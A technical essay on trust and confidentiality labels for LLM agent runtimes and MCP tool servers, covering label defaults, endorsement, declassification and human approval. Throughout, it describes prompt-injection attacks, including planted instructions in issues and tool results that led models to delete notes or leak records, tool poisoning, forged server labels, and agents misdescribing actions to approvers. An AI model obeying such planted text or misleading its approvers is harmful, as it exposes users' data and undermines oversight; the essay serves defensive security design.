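Overly strict labels make an agent less useful. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) measures this for a remote tool that handles data of mixed sensitivity. With a worst-case label on every reply, the agent completed no public posts, and the runtime blocked three attempts. When the label was computed for each call instead, the agent completed two posts and the runtime blocked one attempt. Per-call labels are riskier if the tool remembers data, because a reply may contain data from an earlier call. CaMeL uses per-call labels, based only on the tool's identity and the current arguments.

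Strict labels can also make an agent's answers wrong. If the gateway in GitHub Agentic Workflows withholds some issues and a maintainer asks how many bugs are open, the agent may report too few. According to GitHub, the gateway logs each item it removes, with the author and the reason, so an operator can find the cause.

Microsoft's documentation suggests a dry run for new deployments, in which the runtime tracks labels but blocks nothing. The developer reads the log to see what the runtime would have blocked, and turns enforcement on once the rate of false alarms is acceptable. This finds only labels that are too strict, because data that a lax label wrongly lets through is not logged as a violation. Users also complain mostly about strict labels, so an operator who adjusts labels in response to complaints will mostly loosen them. To find lax labels, someone has to send data known to be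 secret or hostile through every source and confirm that the sinks refuse it.

### Who writes the labels

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, up to April 2026. Eight of the papers propose some form of trust labelling. By the review's classification, a developer or administrator most commonly assigns the labels at deployment, though CaMeL relies on the user to do it and FIDES relies on a security expert.

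None of the 21 production systems offered trust labels to users. The count excludes labels that a platform keeps internal, such as Salesforce's, and predates Microsoft's experimental release in May. Wang and colleagues doubt that the effort of labelling is the main obstacle, because even the designs that need little labelling have not been adopted. They blame a mismatch between labels and the way people think about where data comes from.

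That explanation fits end users better than developers. In Microsoft's example, a few lines of code label `read_issue` by setting integrity to untrusted and looking up whether the repository is public. Writing those lines is easy, but it can be hard to know the right values. A tool's developer knows what the code fetches but not which projects the operator considers secret. An administrator knows the organisation's policy but has rarely read the code. A user may know that a document came from outside, but will not want to label every source.

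Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, considers a tool's developer best placed to write its labels, and lets the operators who deploy the tool change them. This seems sensible, because the developer can state where the data comes from and the operators can decide how far to trust it.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a different arrangement, in which a separate component, called a guard, labels the data from each source, on the grounds that labeling data requires understanding it. A tool server can also send labels itself, as GitHub's does. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that manual labels are costly and may be inconsistent, and that clients cannot simply trust labels from servers on an open market. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed five open proposals for tool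 annotations or related features, including a draft on trust and sensitivity by GitHub and OpenAI.

### One label for a tool, a result or a field

Ntousakis's SAMOS puts labels on tools instead of data. A gateway between the agent and its MCP servers stores two labels for each tool, one for the data it reads and one for the places it writes to. Each label is either high or low confidentiality. An administrator can review these labels quickly, but a fixed label doesn't suit some tools. GitHub's tool for reading files works on both public and private repositories, so a fixed high label marks every public file as confidential, and a fixed low label leaves every private file unprotected.

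Ntousakis suggests two solutions. The tool can report the repository's confidentiality with each result, or the developer can split the tool into one for public files and another for private files. Splitting keeps the labels simple, but the planner has to choose the right tool. The tool for public files must refuse private repositories, or its label will be false.

SAMOS has no integrity label, so it partly relies on the low confidentiality label instead. In the case study, the agent reads a malicious public issue, which marks the session low, and the gateway then blocks the agent from reading a private repository. The runtimes described earlier would allow the read and block the later publication. SAMOS stops the attack sooner, but it would also prevent an agent working on a public bug report from consulting a private file. SAMOS also cannot mark hostile text that arrives through a private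 channel, such as email.

Label granularity matters most when one result combines several sources. For example, a search might find one issue in a public repository and another in a private repository that only Alex and Priya may read.

| Grain | Confidentiality label | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| tool | private for every search | the agent cannot publish results even when all of them are public |
| result | readers {Alex, Priya} for this search | the agent can publish results that are entirely public |
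| field | everyone for the public issue, {Alex, Priya} for the private one | the agent can quote the public issue if the runtime hides the other |

Finer labels are more useful but need more code, and that code can be wrong. GitHub's MCP server labels whole results. In May 2026, gokhanarkan (2026), in *Add ifc label for search_issues tool*, proposed the code for labelling these searches. The first version marked a mixed result as public if any match was public. But the permitted readers of public data are everyone, so the correct join is

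$$\text{everyone} \cap \{\text{Alex, Priya}\} = \{\text{Alex, Priya}\}$$

The first version could have let a stranger make private search results public by opening a public issue that contained the right keywords. The automated tests passed because they expected the same wrong answer. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, found three smaller problems. A human colleague noticed the reversed rule, and the developer corrected it before merging the code the next day.

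A companion commit labels the results of a repository search as public even if some repositories are private. The stated reason is that the caller can already access every match, but a public label means that everyone may read the results. The name of a private repository might reveal an unannounced product, and `post_comment` would accept that name.

Precise labels also take time to compute. A search that returns 30 results from 30 private repositories needs 60 extra requests, because the server has to look up each repository's visibility and its collaborators.

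A developer who labels individual fields has to decide which ones an outsider can influence. GitHub generates an issue's number and date, so a tool could reasonably mark those as trusted. The issue's author chooses the title and their own account name, so both should be untrusted. A label on a result also covers any nested field without its own label, so it is safer to label the whole result untrusted and mark exceptions as trusted. If the developer later adds a field and forgets to label it, the field will then be untrusted.

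### An email from a trusted colleague

Suppose Priya sends Alex an email with a supplier's invoice attached and a paragraph pasted in from the supplier's website. A mail tool that assigns integrity by sender would label the whole email trusted. But the supplier could also have influenced its contents, so the correct integrity label is {Priya, supplier}.

Labelling each field solves the problem for the attachment, because the mail tool can recognise it as a separate part. It doesn't help with the pasted paragraph, which the tool can't distinguish from the sentences Priya typed. The tool's author has to trust either the whole body or none of it.

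Microsoft's documentation lists emails as untrusted, along with issues and web pages. This is the safe choice, but even a genuine emailed request from Priya cannot lead to a protected action without approval. Alex can often avoid the approval step by giving the agent the instruction in his own words, since the runtime trusts its user's messages.

Confidentiality labels are also hard to assign correctly. Microsoft's sales preview example treats the people on an email as its permitted readers. A press release sent only to Alex would then be labeled too strictly. If Priya copies Marco in by mistake, the label is too lax because it allows the agent to send him more.

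### Issues in private repositories

GitHub has changed how it labels issues in private repositories. In May 2026, gokhanarkan added labels to the tool for reading a single issue and marked every issue untrusted, including those in private repositories, because users write them. Microsoft later described the server that provides this tool as labeling issues from private repositories private and trusted. GitHub Agentic Workflows similarly raises every item in a private repository to the level "approved". GitHub's reason is that only collaborators can access such items.

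Restricting who can open an issue doesn't control where its text comes from. A support engineer may paste in a customer's complaint, or a monitoring program may file a crash report containing whatever an outsider typed into a web form. An attacker can therefore get text into an issue without having access to the repository.

As with the mislabelled issue earlier, the triage agent could then change a build script because of the pasted text, but `post_comment` would still refuse private data. Microsoft's example rule for sending a message to a Teams channel protects less because it follows the either-or policy, which allows a message from a trusted context even if the channel's readers aren't authorised. If a private issue were wrongly marked as trusted, the agent could send the company's secrets to any channel it can reach.

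There is a good argument for labeling private issues as trusted, as GitHub does. If they were all untrusted, an agent working for a small team could do little after reading a colleague's bug report. An attacker also needs a person or program inside the company to copy the text into the issue. "Trusted" is a reasonable approximation for a repository where colleagues type every issue by hand, but a poor one for a repository that imports support tickets or crash reports.

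In GitHub Agentic Workflows, an operator can correct this for particular items by choosing a GitHub label in the settings that reduces an item's integrity to the lowest configurable level. An import program could then apply that label to everything it files. The operator also has to set a minimum integrity level, because GitHub applies none to private repositories by default.

GitHub's author-based integrity levels for public repositories are more precise, but they have the same weakness as labelling email by sender. If an owner quotes a stranger's comment, the quoted text is labelled as approved.

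### Missing labels

A runtime also needs a rule for data that nobody labelled. When Microsoft announced FIDES for its Agent Framework on 20 May 2026, it warned that a tool the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. It also asked developers whether they would prefer an untrusted default. Microsoft's later documentation says unlabelled tool results default to untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. Developers can change both default labels.

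The same documentation contains a rule that appears to conflict with the current documented default of (untrusted, public) for a tool that the developer forgot to label. Under this rule, if a tool has no declared integrity and no labels on its results, the result takes the join of the labels on the tool's inputs. The default covers the same situation, and the documentation does not explain which takes precedence. A single content item without a label has a separate default of trusted and public, because Microsoft assumes that the developer wrote it. A developer who relies on the default for forgotten tools should call an unlabelled tool in the installed version and inspect the label.

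The difference matters, as three hypothetical tools show. For the web page and the customer record, the inputs are trusted and public.

| Forgotten tool | Correct label | Default in May 2026 | Later default | Join of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| downloads a web page | (U, L) | (T, L): too lax | (U, L): correct | (T, L): too lax |
| looks up a customer record | (T, H) | (T, L): too lax | (U, L): too lax for secrets | (T, L): too lax |
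| summarises a hidden text that is untrusted and private | (U, H) | (T, L): too lax | (U, L): too lax for secrets | (U, H): correct |

Giving a tool's output the labels of its inputs works for tools that only transform data, but fails for tools that bring in new data. The later default protects integrity, because an unlabelled web page cannot lead to a change in the code, but it still fails open for secrets, so an unlabelled secret can leak.

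If somebody gives the triage agent the customer lookup tool without labeling it, a stranger can file an issue that instructs the agent to look up a customer and post the details. If the model complies, the record arrives as (untrusted, public), the context stays public, and `post_comment` publishes the record. Hiding the record from the planner in a variable would not help, because the planner could still pass the variable to `post_comment`, and the runtime would check the same false label.

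When each half of the label has two levels, the only default that is safe for every tool is (untrusted, private). Microsoft's version has a third confidentiality level above private, for personal data and credentials, so its safe default uses that level instead. The agent could then no longer post publicly after using an unlabelled tool. This is inconvenient, but it brings the missing label to somebody's attention.

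Labels can also go missing during a run. According to gokhanarkan, GitHub's server omits the label from a search result if it cannot look up a repository's visibility or collaborators, to avoid giving a wrong label. This is safe only if the client treats missing labels strictly. With Microsoft's later default, one failed lookup could cause the client to treat a private search result as public.

A client could make a similar mistake when two private repositories have no collaborators in common. The server then sends an empty list of readers, meaning nobody may read the data, and lets the client decide what to do. A client that mistook the empty list for a missing label might treat the data as public. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) explains that GitHub's package only defines the label format and that a separate service enforces the labels, so the developers on both sides must agree on what an absent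 or empty label means.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes requiring labels in MCP tool declarations, which currently offer only optional hints. A client could then reject an unlabelled tool before anyone used it. But some developers might choose whichever label caused the fewest complaints, and a wrong label is harder to spot than a missing one.

### A separate value for unknown labels

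APPA avoids having to guess a default. Kravchenko and colleagues give unlabelled results the value Unknown, which has no place in the ordering of trusted and untrusted. The engine describes data with a pair $(\ell, S)$, where $\ell$ is the join of all the known labels and $S$ is the set of sources whose labels are missing. In the notation used so far, combining two pieces of data gives

$$(\ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2,\; S_1 \cup S_2)$$

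The agent can carry on reading and summarising while labels are missing. When a sink rule needs one of them, the engine looks for a cast, a registered component that supplies a label for the source. For example, a cast could query GitHub to check whether a repository is public. If there is no suitable cast, or the cast fails, the rule's check fails and the engine reports that the label is unknown.

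Each cast has a ceiling $\kappa$, the most permissive label it may return, so its answer $\lambda$ must satisfy

$$\kappa \sqsubseteq \lambda$$

A cast for customer records might have the ceiling "employees only". If its classifier mistakes a record for advertising copy, the record still cannot become public.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a cast can never loosen a known label, and that any check that passes would also have passed if somebody had labelled every source in advance. The second result requires each cast to return a label at least as strict as the correct one, so it still depends on the fourth premise. If a cast is wrong, the ceiling limits the damage.

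For the unlabelled customer lookup, Unknown and a default of (untrusted, private) would both block `post_comment`. With Unknown, though, the refusal identifies the missing label as the problem, and a cast can still resolve the label during the run. In a plain agent loop, a context marked private by default stays private. But using Unknown this way requires somebody to write and maintain the casts.

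### A missing sink rule

Correct labels do not protect a sink that has no rule. Kravchenko and colleagues, for example, used AgentThreatBench, a public set of agent tasks and attacks, to compare APPA with a policy they had written using FIDES's documented settings. In the memory tasks, the agent's stored memories already contained hostile text, and the FIDES policy did not check the path from those memories to the agent's reply to its user. When the system prompt encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 attacks succeeded.

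The rule was easy to omit because a reply to the user hardly looks like a sink, though the user may act on what it contains. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the omission, because the FIDES policy, which lacked the rule, scored higher on usefulness. With a standard prompt, it completed all 150 memory tasks, while APPA completed 71, partly because the scoring program rejected some correct answers that lacked an exact phrase.

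The same policy was too strict in a separate test, where the agent had to send records to particular recipients. The FIDES policy blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries, but also all 30 authorised ones, because it did not link each record to the people allowed to receive it. APPA also blocked the 30 unauthorised deliveries, but completed 24 of the authorised ones. Kravchenko and colleagues caution that these results apply to the policies they configured, not to FIDES in general. The results are still good evidence that one policy can be both too lax and too strict.

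### How label errors add up

If each of an agent's $n$ tools has a probability $p$ of carrying a lax label, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one label is lax is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each tool independently had a 2% chance of a lax label, an agent with 10 tools would have an 18% chance of at least one. With 40 tools, the chance would be $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%. Lowering that to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.13%, or one tool in 780.

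Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because tools from the same server often share labelling code. In GitHub's server, the tool for reading one issue reuses the code that labels lists of issues. With 40 tools and the same 2% rate, the chance of at least one lax label could be from 2%, if the errors always occur together, to 80%, if no two ever occur together. Shared code makes a completely correct set of labels more likely, but a single mistake can then affect many tools. A lax label does harm only if the data can reach a sink that would have refused it under the correct label.

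Nobody has published a general error rate for labels, but even a company can mislabel its own data. In March 2026, GitHub corrected the confidentiality labels on GitHub Actions data and logs, which had been based on an incorrect default instead of the repository's visibility. The same release notes list five gaps in the guard's coverage of GitHub's tools, and the next release classified three more operations that change data. Labels therefore need maintenance as long as developers keep adding tools.

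### Inferring labels automatically

Software could do some of this work. IBM Research describes a method for inferring the labels of MCP-based agents. It analyses the source code and libraries to find out how the agent handles data, and adds information from the deployment settings. It then runs the agent and monitors network traffic and file changes to check the inferred labels against what the agent does. IBM Research reports that combining these steps makes the labels more accurate, but gives no figures.

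The nearest published figure is for a related problem, inferring an MCP server's permissions from its source code. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 80.9% for AgentBound, which does this. If label inference were equally accurate and only a tenth of its errors were lax, about 1.9% of labels would be too lax. An agent with 40 tools would again have about a 54% chance of having at least one lax label, assuming independence. Inference this accurate could produce a useful first draft for a person to review, but it would not be reliable enough to use unchecked.

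Inference from tool descriptions alone is likely to be worse. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tests a program that reads the descriptions of MCP tools and predicts how exposed each tool is to indirect prompt injection. Human evaluators agreed with its risk ratings less often after inspecting the source code.

Microsoft suggests a more cautious method based on MCP's existing annotations. The runtime assumes that every argument may flow into the result. It then labels the result untrusted if the tool interacts with the outside world, and private if the tool requires authentication. This would have protected the customer record in the earlier example if the lookup required a login. It would not protect against hostile text in a company's own database of support tickets. A developer could reasonably annotate the tool that reads the database as closed to the outside world, even though customers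 write the tickets.

Code analysis has the same difficulty, because the code that reads a database does not show who can write to it. Watching the agent run may reveal an outside source, but only if data from that source arrives during the test. Evaluations of these methods should report lax and strict errors separately, because a program that labelled everything (untrusted, private) would never make a lax error, but the agent could do hardly anything with the data.

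## Components allowed to relax a label

Some tasks are impossible if labels can only become stricter. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The web page is untrusted and the payment tool requires a trusted recipient, so a strict runtime has to block the payment even though the user asked for it. Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo's banking tasks, many of which involve reading a file and following its instructions. With GPT-4o, a plain agent loop completed 98.8% of the tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them.

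Practical systems therefore include components that may endorse untrusted data or declassify private data. The sixth premise, that every relaxation is deliberate and safe, requires the label on such a component's output to be correct or too strict, like the label on a source. For ordinary operations, the join ensures this as long as the inputs have correct labels. For a relaxation, the runtime accepts the component's label without checking it. The component is therefore part of the trusted computing base, whether it is a program, a language model or a person.

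### Answers limited by type

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. In FIDES, the planner can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, and the runtime adds the answer's type to its label. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum} \sqsubseteq \text{string}$$

Here, an enum is a choice from a fixed list. A sink rule can accept an untrusted boolean while refusing an untrusted string. If the boolean comes from an email, the sender can change it from no to yes but cannot use it to pass an instruction to the planner.

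A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a ten-option choice about 3.3. For $k$ such choices, the limit is $k \log_2 n$ bits. Eight ten-option answers can carry 26.6 bits, enough to reveal any eight-digit account number one digit at a time.

FIDES's labels cannot show how many inspected values a context contains. The join of a type with itself is the same type, so a context that contains twenty inspected booleans still has the type bool. An operator who wants to limit the total needs a separate counter.

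Capacity is also a poor measure of damage, since 3.3 bits are enough to send a document to the wrong one of ten colleagues. In the meeting example, the planner then extracts the date and participants from the email and passes them to the calendar tool as untrusted data. The policy allows this because it restricts which tool is called but not its arguments. An attacker who supplies the single bit that triggers the call could therefore fill in the whole calendar entry.

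The component that restricts the model to the permitted answers is also trusted. Costa and colleagues propose constrained decoding, which prevents the model from generating anything outside the schema, but they did not use it in their evaluation.

Garby and colleagues show how a program can enforce a fixed list itself. In Python-like notation:

```python
w = endorse(v)
result = w if w in ["bug", "question"] else v
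```

The wrapper endorses a copy of `v` before testing it because a test on the untrusted `v` would make the whole branch untrusted, and an endorsement inside that branch would have no effect. The wrapper returns the trusted copy only if its value is on the list. Otherwise it returns the value still untrusted, and a later sink can reject it.

### Sanitizers and casts

A sanitizer in APPA is a registered program that computes a cleaned replacement for data, for example by removing keys or personal details. Its registration states which labels it may accept and which it may produce. If the permitted output label is public, any key the sanitizer misses becomes public. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a misconfigured sanitizer can create false assurance. It may even be worse than no sanitizer, because people will send it data they would otherwise have withheld.

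Casts, which supply missing labels, are trusted in the same way, although their ceilings limit how permissive a wrong answer can be.

APPA can also open a separate branch of the conversation to read an untrusted page. The branch returns only a record with fixed fields, such as a ticket number, a severity and a component. APPA checks the record's format but not whether its contents are true, so a hostile page can still get a trivial bug reported as critical. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore leave the record untrusted unless the operator explicitly decides otherwise. In their support agent example, the record returns without lowering the main conversation's trust, which assumes the operator has made that decision.

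APPA completes far fewer tasks without these ways around a block. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of a set of corporate tasks. That fell to 35% without the component that suggests how to resolve a blocked call, and to 56.5% without branches.

A declassifier can also be a language model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model receives the protected records and a proposed output, and releases the output if it judges the two to be unrelated. Somebody who can influence the proposed output can try to influence that judgment. Wang and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because the injection that fools the agent may also fool the separate model.

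In Agent libOS, Zhang lets classifiers block a transfer or refer it to a person, but never approve one. A mistaken classifier may therefore fail to stop a transfer, but it cannot override a label check.

### Endorsements written into the program

In the RANDORI agent, the planner model writes endorsements into its program. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the program can extract the account number, endorse it and pass it to the payment tool. The interpreter gives the endorsed value the label

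$$\ell_{\text{result}} = pc \sqcup (i_{\text{target}},\, c_{\text{value}})$$

where $i_{\text{target}}$ is the requested integrity and $c_{\text{value}}$ is the value's existing confidentiality. An endorsement therefore cannot make a secret public, and Garby and colleagues prove that the confidentiality guarantee survives it. The program-counter label $pc$ prevents another abuse. If untrusted data determined whether the endorsement ran, $pc$ is untrusted and so is the result.

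Garby and colleagues tested what happens without endorsements on 16 banking tasks, each run three times without attacks.

| Model | Completed with endorsement | Completed without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

With so few tasks, the confidence intervals overlap widely. The drop is still believable, because three tasks require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file, which is impossible without an endorsement. These three tasks account for nine of the 48 runs, and two of them are difficult even with endorsements.

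Endorsement also carries a risk. The only two injections that succeeded against RANDORI replaced the contents of a file that the user had told the agent to follow. An account number can be any string, so no useful limit on capacity applies. Garby and colleagues argue that the user's request justifies the trust, since somebody who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has delegated the decision to whoever wrote the file. That argument is reasonable if the user has read the file, but weaker if the file has just arrived by email and the user has not read it.

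The planner decides what to endorse before it has seen any untrusted data, so an attacker cannot ask it for an endorsement. But nothing stops an overly permissive planner from endorsing everything. The guarantee therefore depends on the planner correctly judging which data the user meant to trust, as well as on it not being malicious.

One endorsement can also lead to another if the endorsed value helps decide what to endorse next. Garby and colleagues propose marking endorsed values with an extra label and stopping the program if it tries to endorse a marked value again. This rule would not stop any of RANDORI's plans for the banking tasks, because none of them endorses anything twice.

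### Human approval

Many runtimes ask a person to decide when a check fails. According to Wang and colleagues, 15 of the 21 production agent systems they reviewed ask for approval during a run. Kolluri and colleagues prefer approving individual calls to declassifying data in general, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Their claim that no attack succeeds assumes that the person rejects every harmful call caused by an injection.

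Human approval is an unreliable safeguard against dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which one approval prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts.

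Anthropic published these figures to support its own automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than developers on their own machines. Even so, the early refusal rate suggests that asking less often will not be enough. With o4-mini, Kolluri and colleagues' agent Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 instead of 36.8 across the completed AgentDojo tasks). That should reduce fatigue, but the remaining decisions matter most.

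The wording of the prompt is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

Sometimes the agent writes the description that the person approves. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a compromised agent can then describe a harmless action while carrying out a different one. The code that produces the approval dialog therefore belongs in the trusted computing base, and it should generate the description from the actual call instead of the agent's summary.

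Labels can make confirmation dialogs more informative, because the runtime tracks where the data came from without relying on the model. Microsoft's example rule for Teams messages lists the people who would newly gain access. For the triage agent, a useful dialog would state that the comment contains data from a private file, that anyone can read the issue, and that the agent had read a stranger's text before proposing the comment. The prompt "Post build details to issue 42?" would describe the same call but omit all three facts.

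Standing approvals are riskier than one-time ones because they change the sink rule for every later call. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had rules allowing an interpreter such as Python, which permits almost any action. Wang and colleagues note that such permissions widen over time and that no principled mechanism narrows them again. Zhang's one-time releases avoid this because each is tied to the agent, the destination, the exact data, the versions of its sources and the policy in force.

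### Robust declassification

A password checker must reveal something about a secret, because its answer shows whether a guess was right. Noninterference would forbid this disclosure. As defined in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), robust declassification allows it only if an attacker can influence neither whether to disclose information nor what to disclose. In an agent, this means only a trusted context may decide to release private data.

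The usual formal definition compares attacks. Let $P(a, s)$ be what the attacker observes when the agent runs with planted text $a$ and secret $s$. For any two attacks $a$ and $a'$ and any two secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$P(a, s_1) = P(a, s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; P(a', s_1) = P(a', s_2)$$

In words, if one attack reveals no difference between two secrets, no other attack may reveal one either.

This definition is slightly too strict. Suppose a user asks the agent to tell a stranger which of the two release dates in the stranger's issue is correct. The stranger learns the answer by writing two different dates, but learns nothing by writing the same date twice. The definition treats this difference as a violation, although the user decided to answer. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) calls attempts like writing the same date twice inept attacks, and argues that they should not count against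 the program.

Robust declassification limits the harm from a faulty relaxation. Suppose a filter removes keys in known formats but misses one. If any context may use the filter, an attacker can write an issue that tells the agent to pass the secrets file through it, then collect the missed key from the output. Restricting the filter to trusted contexts stops the attacker from choosing the file. The key still leaks if the user asks the agent to publish a cleaned version of that file, but the attacker has to wait for that request.

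Costa and colleagues point out that requiring a trusted action, without also requiring a permitted flow, is a form of robust declassification. Microsoft's Teams rule is an either-or policy that works this way. If the context is untrusted and someone in the channel is not permitted to read the data, the rule prompts the user for approval, so whether an attacker can cause a release depends on the approval dialog.

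Endorsement weakens this protection. Once somebody endorses an email, the context containing it counts as trusted, and the email's author can influence what the agent releases. In Prudentia, a careless endorsement could therefore let an attacker send private data to an unauthorised recipient without further approval. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) explains that the traditional definition can only be enforced by prohibiting all endorsement, and proposes a version that takes endorsements into account. A simpler safeguard for an agent is to require a permitted flow for every release after an endorsement. Garby and colleagues' extra mark on endorsed values would let a sink rule recognise this case.

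### Explicit relaxations or a looser system

Garby and colleagues object that FIDES's relaxations are hard to audit. FIDES does not track secrets through the agent's choice of steps, and it can let small answers pass because of their type. They argue that an auditor cannot tell an intended relaxation from a real leak in any particular run, and they prefer an explicit `endorse` in the program. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) similarly supports marking declassifications because information can then be released only at the marked points, apart from what an observer learns from whether the program makes progress.

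Costa and colleagues defend the looser design as a practical compromise, since tracking every influence on the agent's choices would block too many useful calls. Their rules also have an advantage over explicit endorsements, because an operator can set a rule such as "untrusted booleans may trigger calendar events" once and review it before deployment, while RANDORI's planner writes new endorsements for every request.

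| Relaxation | What an auditor can see | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| endorsement in a RANDORI program | the value, its new label and the line that changed it | whether the value is true and the user meant to trust it |
| approval in APPA | the exact call and who approved it | whether the approver understood it |
| sanitizer in APPA | which sanitizer ran and the label it gave | any secret it missed |
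| type rule in FIDES | an untrusted label with the type bool | whether an attacker chose the answer |
| untracked choice of steps in FIDES | the sequence of calls | whether a secret influenced the sequence |

The objection is strongest for the choice of steps, where no label records that anything leaked. It is weaker for the type rule, because the answer keeps its untrusted label and a log can record which rule accepted it. Explicit relaxations are safer when somebody checks them. RANDORI makes checking possible because its final program exists before the agent reads any real data. Software could list the endorsements in that program and ask the user a specific question, such as whether the agent may pay whatever account the file specifies.

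## Third-party tool servers

The faults in contracts and labels described so far were honest mistakes, but many tool servers come from strangers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected servers from five registries that accept user submissions, one of which listed more than 20,000 servers. An operator who installs such a server relies on its author for the third premise, that tools do only what their contracts say, and often for the fourth, that source labels are correct or too strict. If the author is an attacker, they can deliberately make both premises false.

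Deliberate faults are harder to find than accidental ones because an attacker who controls a server can return correct results to testers and misbehave later.

### Data, arguments and labels

A server supplies data to the agent, receives the arguments of the agent's calls, and may label its own results. A hostile server author can exploit each role differently. Suppose the operator gives the triage agent a stranger's `search_docs` tool, which looks up documentation for software libraries.

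The data a third-party tool server returns can contain planted instructions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, tested this with a small notes server. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one of them. The read-only listing tool returned the titles followed by an instruction to delete a second note. Four of the five low-cost models tested carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. A runtime could have blocked these deletions by labeling the list untrusted and requiring a trusted context for deletion. It would also have blocked the deletion the user wanted, unless it hid the list from the planner.

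The server can also return false data. If a false answer from `search_docs` is correctly labeled, the runtime keeps it out of `write_file`, but the agent can still repeat it in a public comment.

The server also supplies the tool descriptions, which enter the model's prompt before the first call. Planting instructions in them is known as tool poisoning. Costa and colleagues trust the descriptions, which is reasonable only if somebody has reviewed them. If a plain agent loop labelled a third-party description untrusted, the context would be untrusted from the start and the agent could never use `write_file`. The operator therefore has to read and endorse the description or replace it with their own.

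The server can store, sell or forward the arguments it receives. The check before the call is the runtime's last chance to prevent this. A server on the operator's machine may also be able to read files that nobody sent it, unless the operator confines it.

If the runtime accepts labels from the server, the server's author can mark a planted instruction as trusted, and `write_file` will run. A false confidentiality label is less useful to an attacker who runs a remote server, because they can already publish whatever the server receives. It is more useful when the server is confined. For example, a file converter in a container without network access could receive a private file and return the text labelled public, and the agent could then post it.

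The runtime can accept a server's labels without trusting them. Let $\lambda$ be the label the server attaches, $\phi$ the least restrictive label the operator allows for that server, and $\ell_i$ the labels on the call and its arguments. The runtime then uses

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \phi \sqcup \lambda \sqcup \bigsqcup_i \ell_i$$

If the server keeps data between calls, the join must also include everything the agent sent it earlier. Under this rule, the server can make a label stricter but never looser, so a false label can at most make the agent less useful. But an honest server also can't mark anything as trusted when $\phi$ is untrusted. To benefit from such labels, the operator has to trust the server that writes them.

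### MCP's tool annotations

MCP already lets a server describe its tools with four optional hints.

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | Possible use by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no | skip the confirmation if yes |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, instead of only adding to it? | yes | warn the user if yes |
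| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | no | retry after a failure if yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it interact with outside entities? | yes | treat the output with suspicion if yes |

The defaults are the worst-case values, so a client that applies them fails closed when a tool has no annotations. The first three hints describe what a tool does, and only `openWorldHint` concerns the data it may return. None of them labels a particular result.

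Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol recounts the disagreement that led to this rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what clients would do with them otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The compromise was to call all annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

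For enforcement, Hosmer's position follows from the defaults. Each default is the cautious value, so an annotation can only repeat it or loosen it. A client that refuses to loosen restrictions based on an untrusted server's annotations will therefore apply the same restrictions to annotated and unannotated tools, and can use the hints only for display.

Few clients apply the defaults, however. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect to MCP servers. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference, and 32 had no approval step by default. If every application asked the user for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as safe, destructive tools would run without approval in 5.4% of their pairings with applications, down from 60.7%. Users would also see many more prompts. For flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive,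 applications would ask the user in 82.6% of pairings, up from 32.5%.

Yao and colleagues assume that servers are honest. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools annotated as read-only or non-destructive. A hostile author can avoid the prompt just by adding the same annotation.

### Hints, contracts and SEP-1913

A Model Context Protocol post distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. If an annotation is useful only when true, the guarantee belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. Its example is a tool that must not send data out, which calls for network controls or a sandbox.

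By this test, the labels in an information-flow runtime are part of a contract. If the runtime allows `write_file` because a server labeled its own text trusted, the runtime's guarantee depends on that label being correct.

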